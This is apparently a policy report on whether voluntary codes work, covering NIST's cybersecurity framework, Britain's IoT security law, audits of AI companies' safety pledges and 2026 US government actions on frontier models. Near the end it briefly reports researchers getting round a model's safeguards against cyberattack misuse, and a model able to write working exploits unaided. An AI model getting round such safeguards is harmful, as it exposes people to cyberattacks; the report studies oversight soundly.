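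These obstacles make free riding easier, though they don't show that voluntary AI frameworks fail. As King and Lenox point out, a company can hide behind a programme only while outsiders find it hard to judge its performance. Some AI products are easier for outsiders to test than chemical plants are. SiteAdvisor could fill in a website's sign-up form without permission, and researchers can put the same test questions to every public chatbot, whether or not its maker follows the AI RMF. A study on Edelman's model could then compare the results. It would show whether a claim to follow the framework is a reason for trust, but not whether the framework had made any company more careful. Researchers could not test hospital software that only its buyers can use unless the buyers or the vendor agreed.

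## Cybersecurity: voluntary codes before and after legal duties

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for voluntary AI frameworks, because NIST modelled the AI RMF on its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework. The two share a structure and let each organisation decide how much of the work to do. Cybersecurity also offers a rare chance to compare what companies did before and after a voluntary code became law. The British government published a code for internet-connected devices in 2018 and made part of it law in 2024. Researchers counted each year how many manufacturers followed one of its main recommendations.

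### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

NIST wrote the framework after a 2013 executive order on protecting critical infrastructure, such as banks, power stations and water supplies. A 2014 act required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the framework. GAO repeatedly asked whether the federal agencies responsible for the country's 16 infrastructure sectors knew how many organisations used it and whether it helped those organisations.

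In 2018, officials did not know how widely the framework had been adopted. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published that year, made nine recommendations for measuring adoption. According to a summary by PubKGroup, officials said they had not measured it because the framework was voluntary.

GAO's follow-up report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), reviewed 12 organisations that used the framework, and all reported benefits. This is weak evidence, since users who found the framework helpful may be more willing to talk to auditors. Only two of the nine lead agencies, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, had a way to measure adoption in their sectors. Medill on the Hill (2020) links the two agencies' success to their sectors being largely governmental, and adds that GAO did not examine the quality of the agencies' data.

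GAO found that by 2022 agencies had determined adoption in 3 of the 16 sectors, taken first steps in 4 and done nothing in 9. They had identified improvements in two sectors. The clearest figure came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of recommended security controls by about 32%. Most of GAO's earlier recommendations were still outstanding in November 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

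The water figure at least measures what utilities did, rather than what they said about the framework. But these utilities had all asked for a technical assessment, so they were probably more willing than most to make changes, and the assessment may have prompted those changes. The figure also doesn't show whether attackers broke in less often.

Counting intrusions would not show whether the framework makes organisations safer either, because it tells them to look for intrusions, and those that look will find more. Suppose a utility suffers ten intrusions a year and notices two. After adopting the framework, it suffers six and notices five. The utility is safer, but its recorded intrusions have more than doubled. Developers who start looking for failures in their AI systems could produce equally misleading figures.

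Federal agencies have had to use the framework since a May 2017 executive order. It is still voluntary for private companies, as FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure* notes, though regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission can refer to it when judging a company's security. GAO's reviews show that eight years after NIST published the framework, nobody could say how widely most sectors used it. There was also almost no evidence on whether it had made them safer, so the reviews don't show that it failed.

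### Britain's voluntary code

In October 2016, attackers took over about 100,000 connected devices, such as cameras and routers, by trying common factory-set passwords like "admin". They used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, with requests, and sites including Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an assessment by Britain's digital ministry (DCMS), cites an estimate that the attack cost the devices' owners about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth. That is little more than a dollar per device, so most owners had no reason to notice or to complain to the manufacturer.

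The UK government published its Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security in October 2018. (IoT stands for Internet of Things, meaning connected devices.) The code has 13 guidelines, and the government asked manufacturers to start with three: stop using default passwords, give people a public way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. During the consultation on the draft, some respondents asked how the government would make sure that industry adopted the code, according to its *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation*.

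By 2021, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, while DCMS estimated that a law would affect 170. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found default passwords in 9.9% of them. Only four products came with clear information about how long they would receive security updates. Manufacturers could follow the code without pledging to, but these findings suggest that many did not.

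DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) had already concluded that the voluntary approach was not enough and that "decisive action is needed". Its reasons closely match the theoretical case against voluntary standards. Attacks mostly harm people other than the manufacturer and the buyer. Buyers can't see how secure a device is. In a survey of 6,482 consumers, 72% of those who did not rank security among their top four considerations said they assumed manufacturers had already built it in. Companies in a fast-moving market also gain little by delaying a product to make it more secure.

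The ministry also considered a voluntary label, which it estimated would bring a net benefit of £3.7 million over ten years, compared with £6.8 billion for a law. These figures should not count as independent evidence that a law works better, because they follow largely from the ministry's assumptions. It assumed that a law would halve the number of cybercrime incidents, and that only manufacturers who already met the requirements would use the label. It put those manufacturers at 1.8% of the total, representing the three companies that had pledged to follow the code.

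According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, many manufacturers told the government they would rather face regulation than compete on security. Companies in the kind of race that Han and colleagues modelled would have reason to prefer regulation.

### The duties since April 2024

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of connected devices sold to British consumers must not use universal or easily guessed passwords. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say when people who report them will get a reply and further updates. They must also state the minimum period during which they will provide security updates for a product.

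These duties cover only the code's three priorities, and the one on updates is weaker than the code's version. The code recommended timely updates, whereas the law requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates but sets no minimum period.

The sanctions are much stronger than anything in the code. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the ministry that took over the policy, lists a maximum penalty of £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues. The regulator can also stop sales or order a recall. Importers and retailers have duties too, which matters when a device's manufacturer is abroad or hard to identify.

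### Did the law change what manufacturers did?

Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has tracked one of the three priorities since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Its researchers list the makers of popular devices at large retailers around the world and check whether each one publishes a way to report security flaws. They can check this on a company's website without the company's permission.

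The table's third column shows what the share would have been if it had kept rising by 4.35 percentage points a year, its average rate from 2018 to 2022.

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Earlier trend continued | British policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | – | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | – | Consultation on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | – | Second consultation |
| 2021 | 21.6% | – | Decision to legislate |
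| 2022 | 27.1% | – | Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0% (31.1% in the original group) | 31.5% | Detailed duties approved |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 35.8% | Duties in force from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 40.2% | Duties in force all year |

At first sight, the law made no difference, since the figures for 2024 and 2025 are within half a point of the earlier trend. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) also found that the trend had continued but not accelerated, which concerned them.

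However, the group of manufacturers changed in 2023, when *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023) added 121 manufacturers to give a fuller picture of the world market. The share fell because only six of them had a way to report flaws. The later figures include these companies, so comparing those figures with the original group's trend is misleading. If the larger group had improved by 4.35 points a year from its 2023 level, it would have reached 32.7% in 2025. It actually reached 40.5%, a difference of about 38 manufacturers. Some of this difference may be due to turnover, since companies join and leave the list every year, but the law may also have had a sizeable effect.

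The content of the policies is better evidence. The British law requires a timeline for replies. The number of makers with a policy that included a timeline rose from 34 in 2022 to 42 in 2023 and 136 in 2025. The number with a policy but no timeline rose from 56 to 65, then fell to 63. All the net growth after 2023 therefore came from policies with the timeline that the law requires.

Some companies also named the law as their reason. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, list more than a dozen that mentioned it on their websites. Casio, for example, had no way to report flaws in 2023 and then added a page for reporting them, with the Act's initials in its title. The page's form did not work because Casio had set its access permissions incorrectly, but the company still passed the researchers' test.

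### Rules elsewhere and comparisons with other markets

Britain was the first country to require these policies for consumer devices, but manufacturers could expect other laws to follow. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, will apply in full from December 2027. Australia approved rules that match the British ones for devices made from March 2026. A company that published a policy in 2025 may have been preparing for these laws as well.

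If the British law caused the improvement, manufacturers selling in British shops should have improved more than those selling elsewhere. Copper Horse checked the makers of popular devices at a few large retailers in each market. It later added three more British retailers, so the British figures below cover only the three it checked every year.

| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
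| Three in Britain | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| Five in the EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| Three in the United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In 2024, the year the law took effect, the share rose by 13 percentage points in Britain, 7 in the United States and 5 in the EU. We would expect this pattern if the law worked, though the British figure for 2024 covers only 45 entries. In 2025 the share rose most in the United States, by 32 points. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the researchers looked at no more than 15 makers per retailer in 2025, after counting 29 at Walmart the year before.

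The comparison may also understate the law's effect. A company that writes a policy for Britain usually puts it on a public website, so it also counts as an improvement for devices sold in American shops. For the same reason, British law may have made some devices safer in countries with no such law.

Most makers of devices for businesses have a policy, although the British law covers consumer products. Of the 48 that Copper Horse tracks, 42 had one in 2023 and 44 in 2024. Business customers can ask suppliers about security before they buy, which may have done much of what the law does for consumers. Large consumer brands may feel some of the same pressure. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* found that 72% of 75 makers of popular devices had an easily found way to report flaws, though no US federal law required it. People who think standards suffice can fairly point to these companies.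 The law probably mattered more for lesser-known makers whose customers don't ask about security.

The evidence suggests that the law sped up adoption and changed the content of policies, although a slower improvement was already under way. Compliance is incomplete, as 6 of the 15 popular makers checked on Amazon's British site still had no policy more than a year after the duties began.

### A published policy and a secure device

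Publishing a policy is easier than fixing flaws. HackerOne, which handles reports of flaws for manufacturers, publishes how often its clients respond within the times it recommends. Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise-bike maker Peloton did so 11% of the time and the barbecue maker Weber 33%, although some flaws take a long time to investigate. Weber passed their test, and they think it adopted its policy because of legislation like Britain's. Other companies had let their contact details expire or had broken links to their policies.

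Companies' reports about themselves can also differ from what outsiders find. Just before the law took effect, DSIT's researchers surveyed 33 manufacturers, and 19 said they already provided information on how to report flaws for all their products. The researchers also looked for public evidence of this at 70 companies and found it at 24. The two groups were not the same, and some manufacturers refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting non-compliance. We should therefore be cautious about surveys in which AI companies say they follow the AI RMF.

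None of these counts measures attacks. The prediction that a law would halve cybercrime incidents is still an assumption, and the government was collecting evidence from businesses for an interim review of the law in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

### Pledges and labels in the United States

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024, a few days after the British duties took effect. The pledge is for makers of business software, and 68 signed on the first day. They promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords and publishing a way to report flaws.

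The pledge is more specific than a statement that a company uses the AI RMF, because signers are supposed to publish their results. But ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that the goals are not legally binding and that CISA could do little about companies that picked only the goals they liked. Six months later, the pledge had 248 signers. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 had published concrete reports of progress. Most signers still had time left, so this count doesn't show how many failed to meet the pledge.

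Cable was pleased with the reports and gave examples of changes, such as the security company Fortinet making automatic updates compulsory for its customers. We can't tell how many of these changes companies would have made anyway. CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to deliver because, Cable said, customers should be able to see who had signed and then published nothing. This could work for a corporate buyer who reads the reports, but not for one who looks only at the list of signers. Cable also said that CISA wanted an outside organisation to assess progress, so that the agency would not have to judge its own project.

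The pledge was still voluntary in June 2026, when it had 367 signers, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense. The number of signers had grown by almost half since late 2024, which shows that the pledge is popular but not how many signers kept it.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices that builds on NIST's work. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in March 2024. In January 2026, Panesar and colleagues still listed it among measures to come, so there was no record of its effect on security. Buyers in experiments were willing to pay more for devices with good security labels, but the British government had expected few companies to use a voluntary label.

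### Voluntary codes as drafts of later laws

Defenders of voluntary codes can argue that the 2018 code contributed to the British law. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification within four months and a full European standard in June 2020. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) argued that, with international standards in place, it was time "to start to enforce these standards". When the law arrived, industry representatives strongly agreed that a legal minimum was necessary, and the manufacturers DSIT consulted found most of the requirements straightforward. The main exception was the requirement to state how long products would receive updates, which companies found hard to promise when they depended on suppliers around the world.

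In this case, the voluntary code seems to have led to a law rather than prevented one. The government began consulting on a law in May 2019, less than seven months after it published the final code. Opponents can reply that the legal duties came five and a half years after the code, and that people went on buying devices with default passwords in the meantime. But the code can account for only a little of that delay, because most of the time after May 2019 went on further consultation, passing the Act during and after the pandemic, and giving companies time to prepare.

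By contrast, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework binds federal agencies but not private companies in general, twelve years after its publication. A voluntary document can become a draft for legislation, but only if a government decides to use it that way. The British government itself has returned to the voluntary approach for business devices, proposing a new code of practice and measures to encourage companies to follow it.

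The British code was also easy to turn into law because its main guidelines were specific. An inspector can check whether a camera has a default password or whether a company publishes a contact address. Legislators who wanted to make the AI RMF binding would first have to decide what a product such as an X-ray tool must achieve and how to test it.

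## Audits of AI companies: how far voluntary promises are kept

To find out whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises, researchers must first decide, as a legislator would, what each promise requires. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the first major pledges that leading AI companies made to a government.

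### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House said the commitments rested on the principles of safety, security and trust. They were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. They searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

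| Commitment | Average score | One of the questions asked | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Does the company work with others on technical standards for this? | 15 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Does it report its safety evaluations? | 5 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Does it empower its trust and safety team? | 2 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Does it give the government non-public information? | 2 |
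| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find faults) | 35% | Does the testing cover every risk the commitment lists? | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Does it support efforts to help citizens understand AI? | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Does its existing reward programme cover AI systems? | 7 |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders? | 1 or 2 |

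On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met the fewest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The commitment on model weights shows how promises were scored. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to staff who need it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a secure environment. Each promise was scored as one indicator. Anthropic passed two because it had described its security practices and an insider-risk programme, but it failed the one on access because it had not specifically said that only relevant staff could reach the weights. OpenAI also passed two but failed the one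 on insider threats.

According to the paper's abstract, 11 companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was 17%. However, its tables show full marks for Palantir, which would leave 10 companies on zero and raise the average to 23%. The overall average is 53% either way.

### Silence, easy points and the question of cause

The study's main limitation is that it gives companies no credit for practices they do not disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights very well and still get no points because it had not said so publicly. Adobe, for instance, said it had red-teamed its image generator but failed that indicator because it did not make clear which risks it had covered. Companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, but at least one company passed each of the three indicators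 on weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

The scores therefore don't reliably measure what companies did. They better reflect the evidence the public has for trusting those companies, because people can't base warranted trust on security work they have never heard of.

Some scores are also too generous. Companies that don't make audio or image generators got full marks by default for labelling such content. Without that commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

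It is hard to call a low score a broken promise, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model, which the pledge may not have covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that never built such a model could do nothing and still keep its word.

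Even a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. The researchers did not measure what companies were doing before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Their automated search covered all of 2023, so it could include work from before the first pledge. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they had reason to do anyway because it advertises their products.

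The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. As with Responsible Care, self-selection could explain the difference.

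### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major pledge included a promise that was much easier to check. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what leading AI companies agreed to that May. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

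Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, not counting IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names the six that did not publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The same six had no framework in either March or December 2025, and two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in June 2026.

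Companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, before the pledge, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so the pledge can't account for all 12. But some companies published theirs just as the pledge fell due in February 2025, which suggests that a specific task with a deadline had some effect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored 54%.

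Much of the problem was vague language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Scoring such language takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

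Stelling and colleagues scored how strong the promises were, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept them. Both measures matter because a company can improve its compliance record by promising less. If it replaces a promise to stop at a certain level of danger with a promise to consider stopping, the new promise is easier to keep, but a study of compliance alone would miss the change.

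### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both the promises and the conduct of AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms.

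Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Content of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | Expert grades informed by 37 indicators |
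| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three assessments. Google is clearly ahead of Meta in two of them, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework contains firmer commitments in some areas. All three assessments also found that outsiders can verify very little. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

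This agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks, so those two ratings overlap. All three also rely heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

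The experts could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful company could still oppose that policy, so the grade partly reflects whether the company shares a particular view of the risk.

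A stricter audit would need access to the companies themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes turning each framework into a list of specific controls, because reviewers grading vague commitments directly would have too much room for interpretation. Such access is possible. For a risk study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information.

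### Promises that companies weakened or dropped

Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause unilaterally, but the third version, released in February 2026, only commits it to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

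Companies have a serious argument for these changes. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, as in the race that Han and colleagues modelled, and the world may be no safer. But a promise that depends on what competitors do may lapse when competition is pushing companies to take risks, which is when the public most needs it to hold.

According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the frameworks of six companies also indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This can be reasonable. If one company has released a model that can help amateurs break into hospital computers, a second company's equally capable model adds little risk, because the amateurs could use the first one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

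In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that a slowdown or pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

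xAI provides a clearer case of a broken promise. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out.

Other changes were reversals of policy. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their AI. A company that announces such a change has not deceived anyone, but these reversals show that a voluntary ban guarantees little about what a company will do later.

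In other cases, a company keeps its policy but acts differently in practice. The institute's reviewers found that Meta's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy, because Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. They made similar criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have also accepted losses to keep to their stated limits. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In the signalling model, this refusal is stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy, because a company that cared little about those limits would have had good reason to take the money.

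Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is for a company to monitor limits on how customers use its product. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If a company can't see how a customer uses its product, its promises about that use depend on the customer keeping its word.

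Anthropic also held back a powerful model, Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute cites as an example of AI that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released a successor, Fable 5, with added safeguards.

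This suggests that a company will sometimes restrict a model it considers dangerous, even when competition is intense. It is weaker evidence about public promises, since Anthropic was making its own judgement and could have decided otherwise. We also cannot tell how often companies make this choice, because outsiders hear about models that companies openly hold back but may never learn of one that a company sold despite a failed test.

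California has since made some of these promises legally enforceable, and a large developer that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million.

### How many organisations use the AI RMF

The ratings cover a few well-known developers, whereas NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every kind. No reliable figure exists for how many organisations use it. A claim that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted it circulates online, including in a summary labelled as language-model output in Longterm Wiki's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. No known survey supports the claim, so it should not count as evidence.

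Existing surveys mostly cover AI governance in general, and their results depend on the standard each question sets. In the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. In Optro's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025), only 25% of more than 400 risk and compliance professionals reported a fully implemented programme. The samples differed, but so did the standards. A hospital that had just formed a committee could say it was working on AI governance without having a fully implemented programme.

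ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity. It reports that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and that a quarter had no active policy. These figures don't measure whether organisations follow their policies.

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found that 75% of organisations had a policy on using AI, but only 54% had a plan for responding to incidents. This is consistent with organisations doing the cheaper parts of risk management first. Familiarity with frameworks such as the AI RMF was concentrated in large companies. At small companies, it was only 14% for most major standards.

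An organisation can't deliberately follow a framework that nobody there has heard of. AuditBoard describes many respondents to the Optro survey as familiar with the AI RMF, but they may not have tested any system in the way NIST recommends. An organisation might also follow similar practices without using NIST's name for them.

The White House commitments could have produced better evidence. Signatories promised to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". All 16 passed the indicator for this promise because they belonged to a consortium set up by NIST. Membership shows that a company took part in discussions about standards, but it doesn't show whether the company followed any.

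Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have come closer to examining what companies actually do. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) identifies the parts of the AI RMF that matter most for these models. In April 2026, a Berkeley assessment examined how closely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the four companies did so to varying degrees, and that the assessment called for stronger documentation and controls.

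### Whether frameworks reduce harm

No known study has linked use of the AI RMF to fewer harms, and the surveys have not established which organisations use it or how thoroughly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that copying the best practices could make companies substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks reduce risk. Wang and colleagues write that there is little evidence so far on the strengths and weaknesses of either voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI.

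The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison for companies' own frameworks, because it grades current harms separately. These grades reflect safety tests, safeguards and records of real incidents, among other things.

| Company | Published safety framework | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | D− |
| xAI | Yes | F |
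| Z.ai | No | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | D− |
| Mistral | No | F |

The top three companies all have frameworks, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, did better than Meta and xAI, which do. This comparison can't establish whether frameworks help, because it covers only nine companies, the grades rest on expert judgement, and companies with more users have more opportunities to cause harm. Still, the fact that a company had published a framework revealed little about its record. The institute attributes the overall ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulatory environment, which suggests that law may serve some of the purposes that voluntary frameworks serve elsewhere.

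## Case histories: voluntary oversight of advanced AI in the United States and Australia

Ratings and surveys describe AI companies at a single moment. A case history follows one arrangement over time and can show how it works under pressure, including who acts when a model looks dangerous, what powers they use and what they tell the public. It can't show what would have happened in 2026 under a licensing law instead of a voluntary scheme. People also tend to write up cases where something went wrong, so case histories are a poor guide to how often voluntary oversight works without trouble.

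By the start of 2026, the United States and Australia had both chosen voluntary oversight for advanced AI. Events that year tested that choice in both countries.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The White House responded with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which the government could examine such models before release.

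Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which may happen well before the public release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but only average at hacking would therefore not qualify.

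*Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that Trump had planned to sign a version with a longer, 90-day review period on 21 May. He rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Developers might stay away because officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and because hackers would have a strong interest in the files the government collects.

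Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The order also contains a clause to reassure developers: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on that section, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

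### The Fable 5 shutdown

On the afternoon of 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its software would have lost access to the model without warning, even if all its staff were American.

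The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the capability in the demonstration Anthropic had seen was already widely available from other models. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

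Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified. It is clearer that voluntary cooperation did not protect the company. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

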